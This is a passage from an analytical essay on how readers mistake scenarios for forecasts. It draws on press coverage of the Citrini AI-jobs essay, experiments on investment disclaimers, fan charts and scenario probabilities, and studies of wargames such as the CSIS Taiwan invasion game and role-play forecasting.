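The clearest evidence of misreading is in the press coverage. Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years* presented the scenario as something that could happen within two years, and IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* called it a "prediction", the word its authors had rejected.

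A writer can also repeat the disclaimer and still present the scenario as a forecast or as current fact. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the essay "financial fiction" and its future hypothetical, but also describes Citrini as "forecasting" that software companies will default. The article also reports that, according to the essay, software and consulting jobs are collapsing now, although the essay places that collapse in late 2026, months after the article appeared. The essay's use of the past tense probably made this mistake easy to make.

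The rebuttal Lichtenberg described came from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) mocks the idea that anyone could infer future employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, when economists struggle to predict it two months ahead. The firm was right to object to this use of the essay.

Some of Citadel's evidence counts against a forecast of a sudden wave of job losses in the near future. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and a survey showed daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. But Citrini had written that the feedback loops in its scenario "have not begun", so these figures don't conflict with it.

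Other arguments concern the scenario's logic. Citadel pointed out that if companies replaced workers very quickly, demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper again for some tasks. It also argued that output can't keep rising while total spending collapses, because the two are equal by definition. This second argument is correct but affects only part of the scenario. Citrini's economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, with output falling, and before that, investment in AI could make up for weak consumer spending.

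Citadel ended by listing what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption of AI, nearly complete replacement of labour, no government response, little new investment elsewhere and no limit on computing power. This list is the most useful part of the rebuttal because it breaks a long story into conditions that readers can judge separately. If each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Citrini might well reject the second condition, since in its story losing a small share of well-paid jobs is enough to do serious damage.

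In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman also thought the essay's economics were wrong. He argued that AI would lower prices and leave many people with more to spend, so it could cause a recession only if the people and firms it hurt were heavily in debt. He saw no evidence that they were, although the essay's long passages on company loans and mortgages are meant to provide some.

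### Why shares fell

Monday's fall in share prices is weaker evidence of misreading than the headlines are. Even the essay's role in the fall is uncertain. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the essay the main reason for the selling, while Krugman warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day.

There was plenty of other news. City AM linked IBM's fall to a tool the AI company Anthropic had announced that day for working with COBOL, an old programming language that many banks use on IBM machines. Citrini's essay doesn't mention IBM, yet The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) included IBM's fall in its account of how markets reacted to the essay. President Trump was also replacing tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down, and investors feared an American attack on Iran. Software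 shares had been falling for weeks, and the reporter Tom Westbrook put their loss for the year at 24%.

The timing is puzzling too. The essay had been out since Sunday, so traders could have sold as soon as the market opened. But Sosnick (2026) noted in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before falling. Perhaps the essay took a few hours to spread, or later news mattered more.

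On the other hand, Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the losses were concentrated in the industries the essay described. Shares of payment companies, delivery firms and private lenders all fell. There is no obvious reason tariffs would have hurt these companies in particular, so the essay probably caused some of the selling.

Even so, the sellers may not have read it as a forecast. A trader may think a scenario is nonsense and sell anyway because she expects others to sell. If she thinks DoorDash is worth $100 but will trade at $93 by the afternoon, she can sell now and buy it back later. Traders like her could push the price down even if none of them believed the story, as long as they thought others did.

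Other sellers may have read the essay correctly and decided that a crisis was slightly more likely than they had thought. Suppose the scenario would cut the value of the S&P 500 by 38%. A trader who raised her estimate of its probability by 2.6 percentage points would then value the index about 1% lower, since 0.026 × 0.38 is about 0.01. If she also applied an extra discount for risk, an even smaller change in probability would be enough. A 1% fall is therefore consistent with traders modestly raising their estimates of an unlikely event. If most of them had taken the essay for a reliable prediction, prices should have fallen much further.

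A reader can learn from a connection between known facts, as the port reader did when the simulation drew her attention to the cold store, so the essay could have taught investors something even if, as Krugman objects, it contained no new facts. An investor who knew about AI and about life insurers might never have considered that one could endanger the other. Thomas George, a portfolio manager quoted by The Edge Singapore, clearly understood that the essay described a worst case. He said it raised real concerns "even if things don't end up as dire as the worst-case scenario", and that it probably left shareholders with less conviction. Whether the change in prices was justified depends on whether such investors checked the connection or were simply frightened by a vivid story, and we can't tell which from share prices.

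### The missing comparison

The Citrini essay appeared only with its disclaimer, so we can't compare how journalists would have read it without one. The headlines show that the disclaimer didn't prevent every misreading. It may still have stopped many journalists from calling the essay a prediction, or it may have made no difference.

These cases are also famous because something went wrong, which gave people a story to repeat. There is nothing to report when a disclaimer works. Krugman compares the essay to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that newspapers had greatly exaggerated the panic.

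The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenarios came out in the same month as Citrini's essay, with almost the same unemployment rate and a much bigger fall in share prices, but they seem to have alarmed hardly anyone. Both documents had a disclaimer, so that can't explain the different reactions. The Federal Reserve publishes its scenarios every year, follows known rules for their severity and presents them largely as tables, while Citrini told a new story about named companies. Any of these differences could have mattered, and two documents are far too few to tell which did.

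Researchers could help measure the essay's effect on the market by comparing Monday's prices for the companies it named with those for similar companies it left out. This wouldn't show what readers believed. To measure the disclaimer's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read the essay with or without it, then ask both groups how likely they think the crisis is.

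## Warnings, numbers and charts tested in experiments

Researchers have run experiments like this on other warnings and on ways of presenting numbers and charts. Most of these experiments used forecasts or past investment returns, and few used scenarios. Some tested understanding by asking people what a chart showed, while others tested belief by asking what people expected to happen, or action by having them choose an investment. A framing can improve one of these without affecting the others. For example, after reading the port simulation, the councillor might correctly explain that it assumes a closure and still expect the port to close.

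### Warnings about past returns

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and usually buys shares with it. Funds that have done well are generally no more likely than others to do well in future, but many investors buy them for their past returns anyway. The US Securities and Exchange Commission therefore requires fund advertisements that quote past returns to include a warning, usually "past performance does not guarantee future results". Investors who ignore the warning mistake past returns for a prediction, much as readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast.

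Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, showed people advertisements for funds with high past returns. Some had no warning, and the others displayed one with varying prominence, according to CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*. The required warning changed neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. The experiment also suggested that a stronger warning would work much better. The stronger warning, which Newall and Parker quote in *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, was that readers shouldn't expect the past returns to continue, because funds that beat their rivals generally don't keep doing so and strong results are often luck.

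In seven experiments, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021, *Fooled by Success*) found that investors understand the standard warning that past performance "does not guarantee" future results, but misapply it. Many people think a run of good results will continue, and the warning doesn't contradict them, since a fund can be a good bet without being a guaranteed one. Stronger wording reduced people's preference for funds with longer winning runs, but only if it directly addressed the belief that such runs continue.

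In one of these experiments, 167 people compared two funds with the same average return. One fund's returns had risen for 4, 7 or 11 quarters in a row, and the other's had no pattern. Only some participants saw the standard warning. Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, too few to rule out a small benefit from the warning, so the case against it also depends on the other experiments.

The disclaimer "not a forecast" seems to have the same weakness as the standard warning, because a reader can accept that Citrini was not predicting a crisis and still conclude from its essay that one is coming.

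Newall and Parker compared four short warnings. They asked 1,003 Americans to choose one of four funds with similar strategies, and showed each person one warning at random. The fund with the highest past return, 8% a year, charged the highest fee, 2%, while the fund with the lowest past return, 2%, charged 0.5%. Low fees are a much better guide to future returns than past performance is, so the cheapest fund was the right choice.

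| Warning, in brief | Chose the highest past return | Chose the lowest fee |
|---|---|---|
| Past performance does not guarantee future results | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 32.7% | 17.9% |
| Some people go by past performance, but low-fee funds do best | 28.4% | 20.7% |

The last warning worked best, perhaps because it was the only one that both described the mistake and gave readers something to use instead. But Newall and Parker designed it to make people compare themselves with other investors, which could equally explain its success. Nearly four in five people who saw it still didn't choose the cheapest fund, though a better choice would have earned them at most six cents more. Every group saw some warning, so this experiment can't show whether the standard one is better than none.

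Expert readers may need a good warning as much as anyone. In this study, people who knew more about finance were more likely to chase past returns.

The standard warning also did poorly when people made many decisions in a row. The University of Leeds' *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions* describes experiments in which about 1,600 US investors chose between two funds over 60 simulated months. The university concluded that the warning did little to improve their choices and needed rewording.

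A warning can change what people think of a document without changing how they use it. In an experiment by Asay and Hales, reported in the magazine CFO, participants read a press release containing a beverage company's projections. Half of the releases included a 120-word warning against relying on the projections too heavily. People who saw the warning rated the information 4.86 for reliability on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.36 for those who didn't. Yet when asked to value the company again, both groups lowered their earlier estimates by about the same amount. If an author tests a caveat only by asking readers how reliable the simulation seems, the caveat may appear to work even if it doesn't change how they use the simulation.

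Warnings can also do harm. In *Don’t look here*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested risk warnings in tweets advertising financial products and found that people were less likely to choose tweets with warnings. In two of the experiments, only one type of product suited the participant's needs, and a warning made people 7–14% less likely to choose it, probably because they shopped around less. If only one scenario in a set has a caveat, readers may skip that scenario in the same way, even if it is the one they most need to plan for.

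### Probabilities in a table of scenarios

One large experiment did use scenarios. EU law requires sellers of certain investments to give buyers a short document with "performance scenarios", which show how much money they might get back. Firms and national governments worried that investors would take these scenarios for best-estimate forecasts and expect too much. The European Commission's *Consumer testing services* (2020) describes an online test of several versions of the document with 7,684 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden who made or shared their household's financial decisions.

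Some people saw the version then in use, which showed stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios without probabilities. Others saw a version that stated how many times out of 100 the investment would end up below the unfavourable, moderate and favourable scenarios. This version also replaced the stress scenario with a minimum return and left out results for shorter periods.

Few people understood the stress scenario. When asked to pick the best description of it, 26% of those looking at a fund and 29% of those looking at a structured product, a more complex type of investment, chose correctly.

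The probabilities helped a small minority. To test whether people understood them, the researchers asked how many times out of 100 the investment would end up above the favourable scenario. For example, if the document gave 90 times out of 100 for ending up below it, the answer would be 10.

| Investment | Correct without probabilities | Correct with probabilities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
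| Funds | 13.7% | 22.9% | 9.2 points |
| Structured products | 8.6% | 12.5% | 3.9 points |
| Insurance-based products | 11.1% | 22.5% | 11.4 points |

People who had no probabilities could only guess or infer the answer, so the last column is a rough estimate of how many people the numbers helped. For funds, the gain was larger, at 16 points, when the question used the document's wording and people could copy the answer. Authors should therefore print the number readers need. If the important question is how likely prices are to rise by more than 5%, the summary should give that probability, not the probability that they won't.

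Adding probabilities made no significant difference to which of two similar products people chose, and about two thirds picked the better one whichever version they saw. The EU's three financial regulators, the European Supervisory Authorities, took this as a sign that the existing table might not need much change (*Draft Final Report following consultation on draft regulatory technical standards*, 2020). But people might have based their choice on something else in the document, in which case the result doesn't show that the table is good. The test may also have missed a better design. The regulators had proposed three more options, but the Commission left them out over the regulators' objections because it doubted that they were legal or practical.

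Some versions also showed ten years of past returns. For funds, 66% of people agreed that nobody can accurately predict the likelihood of future returns, because the future can differ from the past. But 39% of the same group wrongly thought that a fund's profitable years gave them a better-than-average chance of making money, and 37% thought the next return was more likely to match the latest one than an older one. This fits Johnson and colleagues' finding that people can understand a warning but fail to apply it.

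People did worst on a question about the most probable value of the investment. Only about 7% of those looking at a fund answered correctly, whether or not they were shown probabilities. But the researchers counted the median as correct, when the most probable value is the mode, so some of the people marked wrong may have understood the document correctly.

Other results are hard to interpret because several things changed at once. The share of people who could tell which fund guaranteed a positive return rose from 24% to 31%, probably because of the new minimum figure rather than the probabilities. The researchers also excluded 4,678 people for rushing through the test, so actual buyers may well understand less than these results suggest.

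### A chart of climate scenarios

Suppose the port simulation gives a price rise of 1% to 3% for a two-week closure and 5% to 9% for a three-month one. The two ranges differ because the closures differ in length, while the spread within each range reflects how accurately the model can predict prices. A reader who doesn't separate these will take the results as a single uncertain forecast of 1% to 9%.

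Climate charts cause this confusion. For *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015) interviewed 43 people for about 50 minutes each about a chart from the IPCC's 2007 report. On the chart, three coloured lines show warming under three emissions scenarios. The shading around each line shows how much the climate models differ, and grey bars at the side give the likely range of warming for six scenarios.

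Three of the interviewees were climate scientists, and they read the chart easily. The other 40 included politicians, officials, journalists, designers and academics, and none of them could clearly tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Many took each line for a separate model. "I see here three models, the red, green and blue one", said a professor of agricultural science. They attributed the whole spread to errors in the models and overlooked the effect of people's choices about emissions. Some concluded that climate science was too uncertain to be much use for policy.

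These readers could read charts reasonably well. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.76 on tasks such as reading a temperature off a line, but 0.29 on understanding what the chart meant. Before seeing the chart, most had understood in principle that a scenario and a model are different things.

The chart also had a fourth line, which showed what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations stayed at their 2000 level. It was the lowest, so people assumed it was the best available outcome, but it was an idealised case for comparison. A scenario that nobody could bring about can look like an option if it is on the same chart as the others.

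The climate scientists considered the grey bars highly relevant to policy, but every decision maker and communication specialist wanted to remove them, which shows how hard it is for experts to judge a chart for other people.

The study is good evidence that educated readers misunderstood this chart. It wasn't a controlled experiment, because everybody saw the same chart, so it doesn't show which change would have helped. McMahon and colleagues suggest that explicitly stating where the uncertainty came from, as David Budescu and colleagues had recommended in 2009, might have prevented the misunderstanding. For the port, an author could draw a separate chart for each closure, or write "if the port closes for three months" directly on the line.

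### Fan charts and forecast errors

*Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper by McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), compared charts. This McMahon is not the one cited earlier. The researchers recruited 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics students, journalists and central bank staff. Each person saw five forecasts of inflation in an imaginary economy, each in a different format with a short explanation, and earned a bonus for correct answers.

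There were six formats. The point forecast was a single line. The fan chart added shaded ranges with a 70% and a 90% chance of containing the outcome, while the range chart marked only a 99% range. The box-and-whisker plot showed the middle half of the likely outcomes as a box and the rest as thin lines. The dot plot had one dot for each of nine forecasters, and the speedometer was a dial with a probability for each coloured section.

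| Format | Public: found the most likely value | Public: found the probability of a given range | Experts: found the probability of a given range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Range | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dot plot | 78% | 1% | 0% |
| Box-and-whisker | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | 86% | 42% | 65% |

Point forecasts and dot plots contain no probabilities, and people seem to have received no credit for noticing this, so the scores of zero for these charts mean little. Half of the public thought the point forecast showed little uncertainty, and more than three quarters gave a specific probability that they could not have got from either chart. Nearly all the experts realised that they needed more information. A chart with one dot for each AI model's prediction would probably mislead the public in the same way, because the spread of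 the dots shows only how much the predictions differ.

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues judge the fan chart best overall, based partly on which formats people liked. The speedometer had a slightly higher combined accuracy score than the fan chart among the public (0.73 against 0.71), but both groups found it the hardest format to understand.

The second experiment tested what happens after a forecast turns out wrong. The paper's abstract lists 1,600 participants, but its description of the method refers to 1,600 observations, with each person taking part twice, which would mean about 800 people. Participants predicted inflation at each of four stages. The table shows how many gave a prediction within half a percentage point of the central bank's forecast for the final year.

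| Stage | What participants had just seen | Close to the bank's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A | Twelve years of past inflation and forecasts | 65% |
| B | The bank's new forecast, as a point or a fan chart | 90% |
| C | Actual inflation, which differed from the forecast | 65% |
| D | An updated forecast in the same format | 84% |

A single error was enough to undo the forecast's influence, and the bank's next forecast only partly restored it.

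At first the fan chart was slightly less persuasive than the point forecast, leaving people 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast. It helped after "unlucky" errors, which moved inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up. After these, people who had seen the fan chart stayed 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than those who had seen the point forecast. The difference was 0.12 points if the error was also large, and 0.25 if inflation had also come in too high.

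This is probably because a fan chart makes an error less surprising. Suppose a bank forecasts 2% inflation and the actual figure is 4%. Someone who saw only "2%" has more reason to doubt the bank's next forecast than someone who saw shading from 0% to 4% and already knew that 4% was possible. Fans covering 70% and 90% of outcomes gave similar protection, which suggests that admitting the uncertainty mattered more than showing exactly how much there was.

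Fan charts had a narrower benefit than the paper's phrase "insurance policy" implies. The two formats did not differ significantly at stage C across all errors, lucky and unlucky. None of the differences at stage D was statistically significant either, although the paper concludes that the protection lasted into that stage.

Staying close to the bank's forecasts was also the right response in this experiment, because the researchers had made those forecasts the best possible and the fan charts accurate. A simulation may deserve to lose its readers' trust after a large error, and shading that is too wide could lead readers to keep trusting a bad model.

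Fan charts did less to correct people's own overconfidence. Participants had to give a range that would "almost certainly" include the true inflation rate. The middle half of past inflation rates covered a range of 1.25 points, and between 65% and 75% of participants gave a range narrower than that. If inflation followed a bell curve, a range with a 95% chance of including it would have to be about 3.6 points wide. A typical participant's range was about 1 point wide, and seeing a fan chart widened it by about 0.07 points, or 0.12 points if the fan covered 90% of outcomes. But participants earned more for narrower ranges, so they may have been less overconfident than they seemed.

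These were all forecasts. The researchers also wrote questions about scenario charts, such as whether the scenario's outcomes are certain or only likely if the event happens, but the paper gives no results for them. A fan chart of prices during a port closure would probably help readers understand how uncertain prices would be if the port closed. It would not help someone who expects a closure that never happens. It could even make that mistake more likely, because readers used to fan charts in central bank reports might assume they are looking at a forecast.

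### Ranking the framing devices

This ranking is by the strength of the evidence that each device helps readers.

| Rank | Device | Evidence | What it measured | Tested on scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A warning that contradicts the specific mistake | Several experiments by different teams, with modest benefits | Belief and action | No |
| 2 | A fan chart with its probabilities explained | One paper with two experiments, with clear gains in understanding | Understanding and belief | No |
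| 3 | Probabilities beside each scenario | One very large experiment, in which they helped about 4% to 11% of people | Understanding and action | Yes |
| 4 | Labels that separate scenarios from model error | Interviews that found the problem but did not test the solution | Understanding | Only the problem |
| 5 | A general disclaimer | Several experiments that found little or no benefit | Belief and action | No |

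The order of the first three is debatable. A reader who cares most about tests on real scenarios could put probabilities first, since the European experiment was the largest and the only one to use real scenarios. Probabilities are third because they helped so few people and did not change which of two similar products people chose. Presenting them in a different layout might help more. Plain text worked much better than a chart in Joslyn and Savelli's temperature experiment, but neither the European test nor the Bank of England's compared its formats with a simple sentence.

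General disclaimers are last because several studies found that they did little. "Not a forecast" might work better in a scenario than "past performance does not guarantee future results" does in a fund advertisement, because the two kinds of document are so different. It is also accurate and short, so an author has little reason to remove it, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

For the port, a more specific warning could read: "This simulation assumes that the port closes, so it doesn't show how likely a closure is. The port's insurer puts the chance at 10%." Like the best of Newall and Parker's warnings, this describes the mistake and gives readers something better to use. It also states the probability in words, so readers don't have to subtract. We can still only guess how it would affect readers of scenarios, so an author should test it on some of them before relying on it.

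## Using the results of wargames

The outcome of a wargame depends partly on its players' choices, whereas the outcome of a bank stress test is calculated. Most professional wargamers say the result is not a prediction, yet officials who have played in a game may rely on its result for years.

### How a game produces its result

A wargame's designer starts with a scenario that sets out who is fighting, over what and with which forces. The players split into opposing teams, discuss their options and write orders. Someone then decides what happens when the teams' orders conflict, a step called adjudication. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes a typical game at the US Naval War College, in which experts debate each clash and sometimes roll dice. Other games use written rules, and umpires decide anything the rules don't cover.

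The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, relied mainly on rules in a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) gives the example of 24 Chinese bombers firing 96 missiles at three American warships. The staff roll a 20-sided die for each of four groups of missiles. A roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, 7 to 13 means one, 14 to 17 means two, and 18 or 19 means three, while a 20 destroys all the ships. In the example, rolls of 13, 3, 15 and 2 give three hits, one on each ship, which puts all three out of action.

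The designers had settled much of the outcome before anyone rolled the dice. They assumed that an interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping a missile and that ships fire two at each one. Both interceptors miss 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so interceptors stop 91% of missiles. With launch failures, jamming and other defences included, about 7% of supersonic missiles hit a ship. But in past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves, 34 of 124 missiles hit, or 27%. Cancian and colleagues thought the 70% looked optimistic, and they also tried a version in which 25% of missiles hit. A player who loses a fleet may blame the dice or her own orders when the assumption about interceptors mattered more.

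Designers also decide what the players cannot do. In the CSIS game, China always invaded, Taiwan always resisted, and an opening bombardment always destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force. The players commanded military forces but made no political or nuclear decisions. Some proposed imaginative cyberattacks, which the rules excluded unless the country had already demonstrated the ability.

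### Why wargamers say that games don't predict

Compton and colleagues say that games are "not predictive models" and that the value of games lies in showing how people decide under pressure. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Ellie Bartels of the research institute RAND advises officials to use another method if they want a numerical answer.

A game is slow and expensive to play, so most designers have few results. In one play of the CSIS game, the Chinese player tried to guard China's own coast while invading Taiwan, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. If this had been the only play, CSIS would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. Further plays with other strategies showed that this result was exceptional.

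Comparing two plays can also mislead. Cancian and colleagues describe a pair that differed in only one assumption, the competence of Taiwan's army. One group of players fired its missiles as fast as possible and the other saved them. They did so because they preferred different tactics, not because of the army's competence.

Designers also cannot test every combination of assumptions. The CSIS team played its wargame 24 times and identified 25 uncertain assumptions. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2²⁵ combinations, or more than 33 million.

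Players in a wargame differ from the leaders they represent. They have less information about the other side, they know that nobody will die, and they don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. When American analysts play the Chinese side, their choices may mainly show what American analysts believe about China.

In *Wargames & the Scientific Method* (2017), Eric Murphy, a US Air Force officer, argues against part of the usual view, saying that games can test hypotheses as well as suggest them. Cancian and colleagues describe a similar use of games, in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg varied whether players lost a drone or a crewed aircraft and compared their responses. With enough groups, a design like this can show that a change in the scenario affects players' choices, but not whether it would affect a president's choices in the same way.

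Replacing umpires with software can make a game look more like a forecast. Players can argue with an expert who rules that a missile sank their ship, but Compton and colleagues warn that people often accept the same ruling from a model without question. They suggest running models before the game, to give the umpires a range of likely results, and using AI afterwards to sort through the notes. Some researchers, including Payne, have had language models play the game themselves.

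### Why results persuade people anyway

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, agrees that games don't predict. But in PolicyEd's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), she says that senior officials often rely on lessons from games they played earlier, and that a realistic game can persuade them far more than a laboratory model can. Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* claims that players remember their pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives. These claims come from people who run games rather than from experiments, but they fit the laboratory finding that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

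The most famous endorsement of wargaming came from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He told the Naval War College that so many officers had played out a war with Japan in so many ways that, apart from the kamikaze attacks, "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise". This is a good argument for playing many different games, but it isn't evidence that any one of them was a good forecast, since a large enough collection will probably include something close to the real war.

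Sponsors know how persuasive wargames are. Schneider says organisations have changed the rules to get a particular outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. Bartels points out that many designers are contractors who want to please their clients. A sponsor may hold a game mainly to win support for an idea, which Murphy lists as a recognised use.

Outsiders can rarely check a leaked result. In 2021 a US Air Force general told reporters that in the service's games about China "we were losing faster". The games were classified, so the public could not see their assumptions. Cancian and colleagues note that the Pentagon sets many of its games far in the future, sometimes 20 years ahead, and often chooses hard cases to test its limits. They also complain that many leaked results look self-serving because they support programmes the agency running the game already favours. A defeat in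 a deliberately hard game, like a bank's loss in a severe stress test, is weak evidence of what will probably happen.

### The CSIS Taiwan game

CSIS published far more about its game than the Pentagon usually publishes about its own. CSIS set the invasion in 2026 and played a "base scenario" three times, using the assumptions the team thought most likely. In the other 21 plays, it changed one or more of those assumptions.

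| Assumption | Base scenario | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| When the United States fights | Immediately | After a delay, or never |
| Japan | Allows US forces to use their bases, and fights if attacked | Stays neutral, or fights from the first day |
| A common US long-range missile | Can hit moving ships | Can hit only targets on land |
| Taiwan's ground forces | As competent as China's | Less competent |
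| US strikes on mainland China | Allowed | Forbidden |

China lost decisively in two of the three base plays, and its troops ran out of supplies within ten days. In the third, Chinese troops captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and the team scored the play as a stalemate "trending against China". Responsible Statecraft (2023) reports estimated losses in the base scenario of 270 aircraft and 17 ships for the United States, and 155 combat aircraft and 138 ships for China.

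The other plays had less clear outcomes. According to The Debrief's *A Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Becomes Less Likely After Recent War Games*, 18 of them used pessimistic assumptions. About 17% of those (which would be three plays) ended in a clear Chinese defeat, and none in a clear Chinese victory. The rest were stalemates, most of them going against China. CSIS's summary says the defenders "defeated" the invasion in most scenarios, so it seems to count many of these stalemates as Chinese defeats. That may be reasonable, but it depends on the staff's judgment. Most plays stopped after about three weeks of imagined fighting, though a full campaign would generally take months.

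As with Payne's games, the share of plays that China lost depends on the mix the designers chose, so it isn't the probability that China would lose.

Cancian and colleagues conclude that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 would probably fail if four conditions held: Taiwan resists, the United States joins within days and with its full strength, US forces can use their bases in Japan, and they have enough air-launched long-range anti-ship missiles. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 41% chance that all four held, so someone who remembered only that China would lose would be far too confident.

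This conclusion is a conditional forecast, although Cancian and colleagues say that the outcome of any single play is "not predictive of the future". They also say that modelling an invasion does not imply that one is probable. But elsewhere they write that in three weeks the United States "will suffer" about half the casualties it suffered in 20 years in Iraq and Afghanistan, so readers had some reason to take the report as a forecast of how a war would go.

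### How headlines reported it

News reports kept different parts of the conclusion. AFP's *In wargame exercise, China fails to take Taiwan* (2023) mentioned the wargame in its headline and the condition that the United States helps in its first sentence. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* left American help out of its headline but included it in its first sentence. The line between them said that the base scenario "predicts" 3,200 deaths or losses among American troops and 10,000 among Chinese troops. The EurAsian Times' *10,000 PLA Troops Killed, 150 Fighter Jets Shot Down* continued its headline with "US Predicts What Would Happen If China Invaded Taiwan", which presented a research institute's game as a prediction by the United States.

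These headlines at least kept the condition that China invades, while The Debrief's made a claim about how likely an invasion is. The game did not test that, because nobody playing China could decide against invading. Reading about the losses could have deterred Chinese leaders and so made an invasion less likely, but the game contains no evidence that it did. Stimson Center's *Is a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan the Most Likely Scenario?* (2023) asks whether all-out war would be Beijing's least preferred option, and suggests economic pressure or a blockade as alternatives.

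### What a combat game can't answer

In *Wargames Can’t Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Timothy Heath (2023), a defence researcher at RAND, objects to using games about combat to study how to prevent a war. He argues that working out whether a missile sinks a ship requires data about missiles and ships, while working out whether a leader would start a war also requires knowledge of the economy, domestic politics, alliances and what the leader hopes to gain.

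Most designers take today's world and add a crisis over Taiwan. Heath thinks this is a mistake, because today's world contains all the reasons that have kept China and the United States at peace. By the time they fought, they would probably have been bitter enemies for years. Wars between great powers have also tended to spread and draw in other countries, whereas the wars in Taiwan games usually stay in the region. He would base the political side of a scenario on countries that did go to war, though he admits it would still be crude.

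The CSIS team avoided part of this problem by not letting players make the political decisions and by varying those decisions between plays. Its report still recommends that the United States strengthen deterrence immediately. The game can support the narrower claim that more anti-ship missiles would make an invasion harder. Whether Chinese leaders would notice the missiles and decide not to invade depends on how they think, which the game did not test.

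### Evidence that role-playing can predict decisions

Some experiments challenge the view that games can't predict. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting how six real disputes had ended. Some people, mostly students, read a description and used their own judgment. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made forecasts from the same material. Other participants, again mostly students, acted out the dispute in the roles of the people involved, usually for up to an hour. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions.

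| Dispute | Guessing | Own judgment | Game theorists | Role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A plan to share a sales channel | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's risky product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
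| Average correct | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Role-playing beat individual judgment in all six disputes. It was even more useful when Green combined the groups' answers, since most groups chose the right decision in five of them.

The people using their own judgment in this study were not experts, but expertise doesn't seem to help much. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. In another test with eight conflicts, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) found that 62% of role-play forecasts were right, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using their own judgment. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reports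 that 60% of forecasts were right when novices acted out nine conflicts.

Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, reviewed the first study and found that its design favoured the game theorists, so role-playing's real advantage over them was probably larger than the study measured. But the review was hardly independent, since Armstrong and his colleagues had collected 119 of the study's 158 role-play forecasts.

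The experiments have other weaknesses. Green did not randomly assign all participants to a method, and only 21 of the 558 game theorists he contacted sent forecasts in the first round. The lists contained only a few possible decisions, but a leader in a crisis can do something nobody has listed. None of the first six disputes was a war. The descriptions might have contained hints, because at least some of the writers knew how the dispute had ended. But everyone received the same descriptions, so hints alone don't easily explain why the role-players did so much better.

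These results can be reconciled with the professional position. Green's participants predicted one decision in a real dispute, while the CSIS players started with a war that may never happen and whose outcome depended heavily on untested weapons. Role-playing may therefore be a good way to forecast how people will respond once a conflict is under way, but the experiments give no reason to trust it on whether the conflict will start or who would win a battle.

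People also tell stories of leaders who ignored a role-play that turned out to be right. *Role Playing* (2020) describes how senior American officers acted out the bombing of North Vietnam and found that limited bombing would fail. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. People are more likely to retell a story like this than one about a role-play that leaders were right to ignore, so such stories are weak evidence of how often the method works.

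### Errors in professional games

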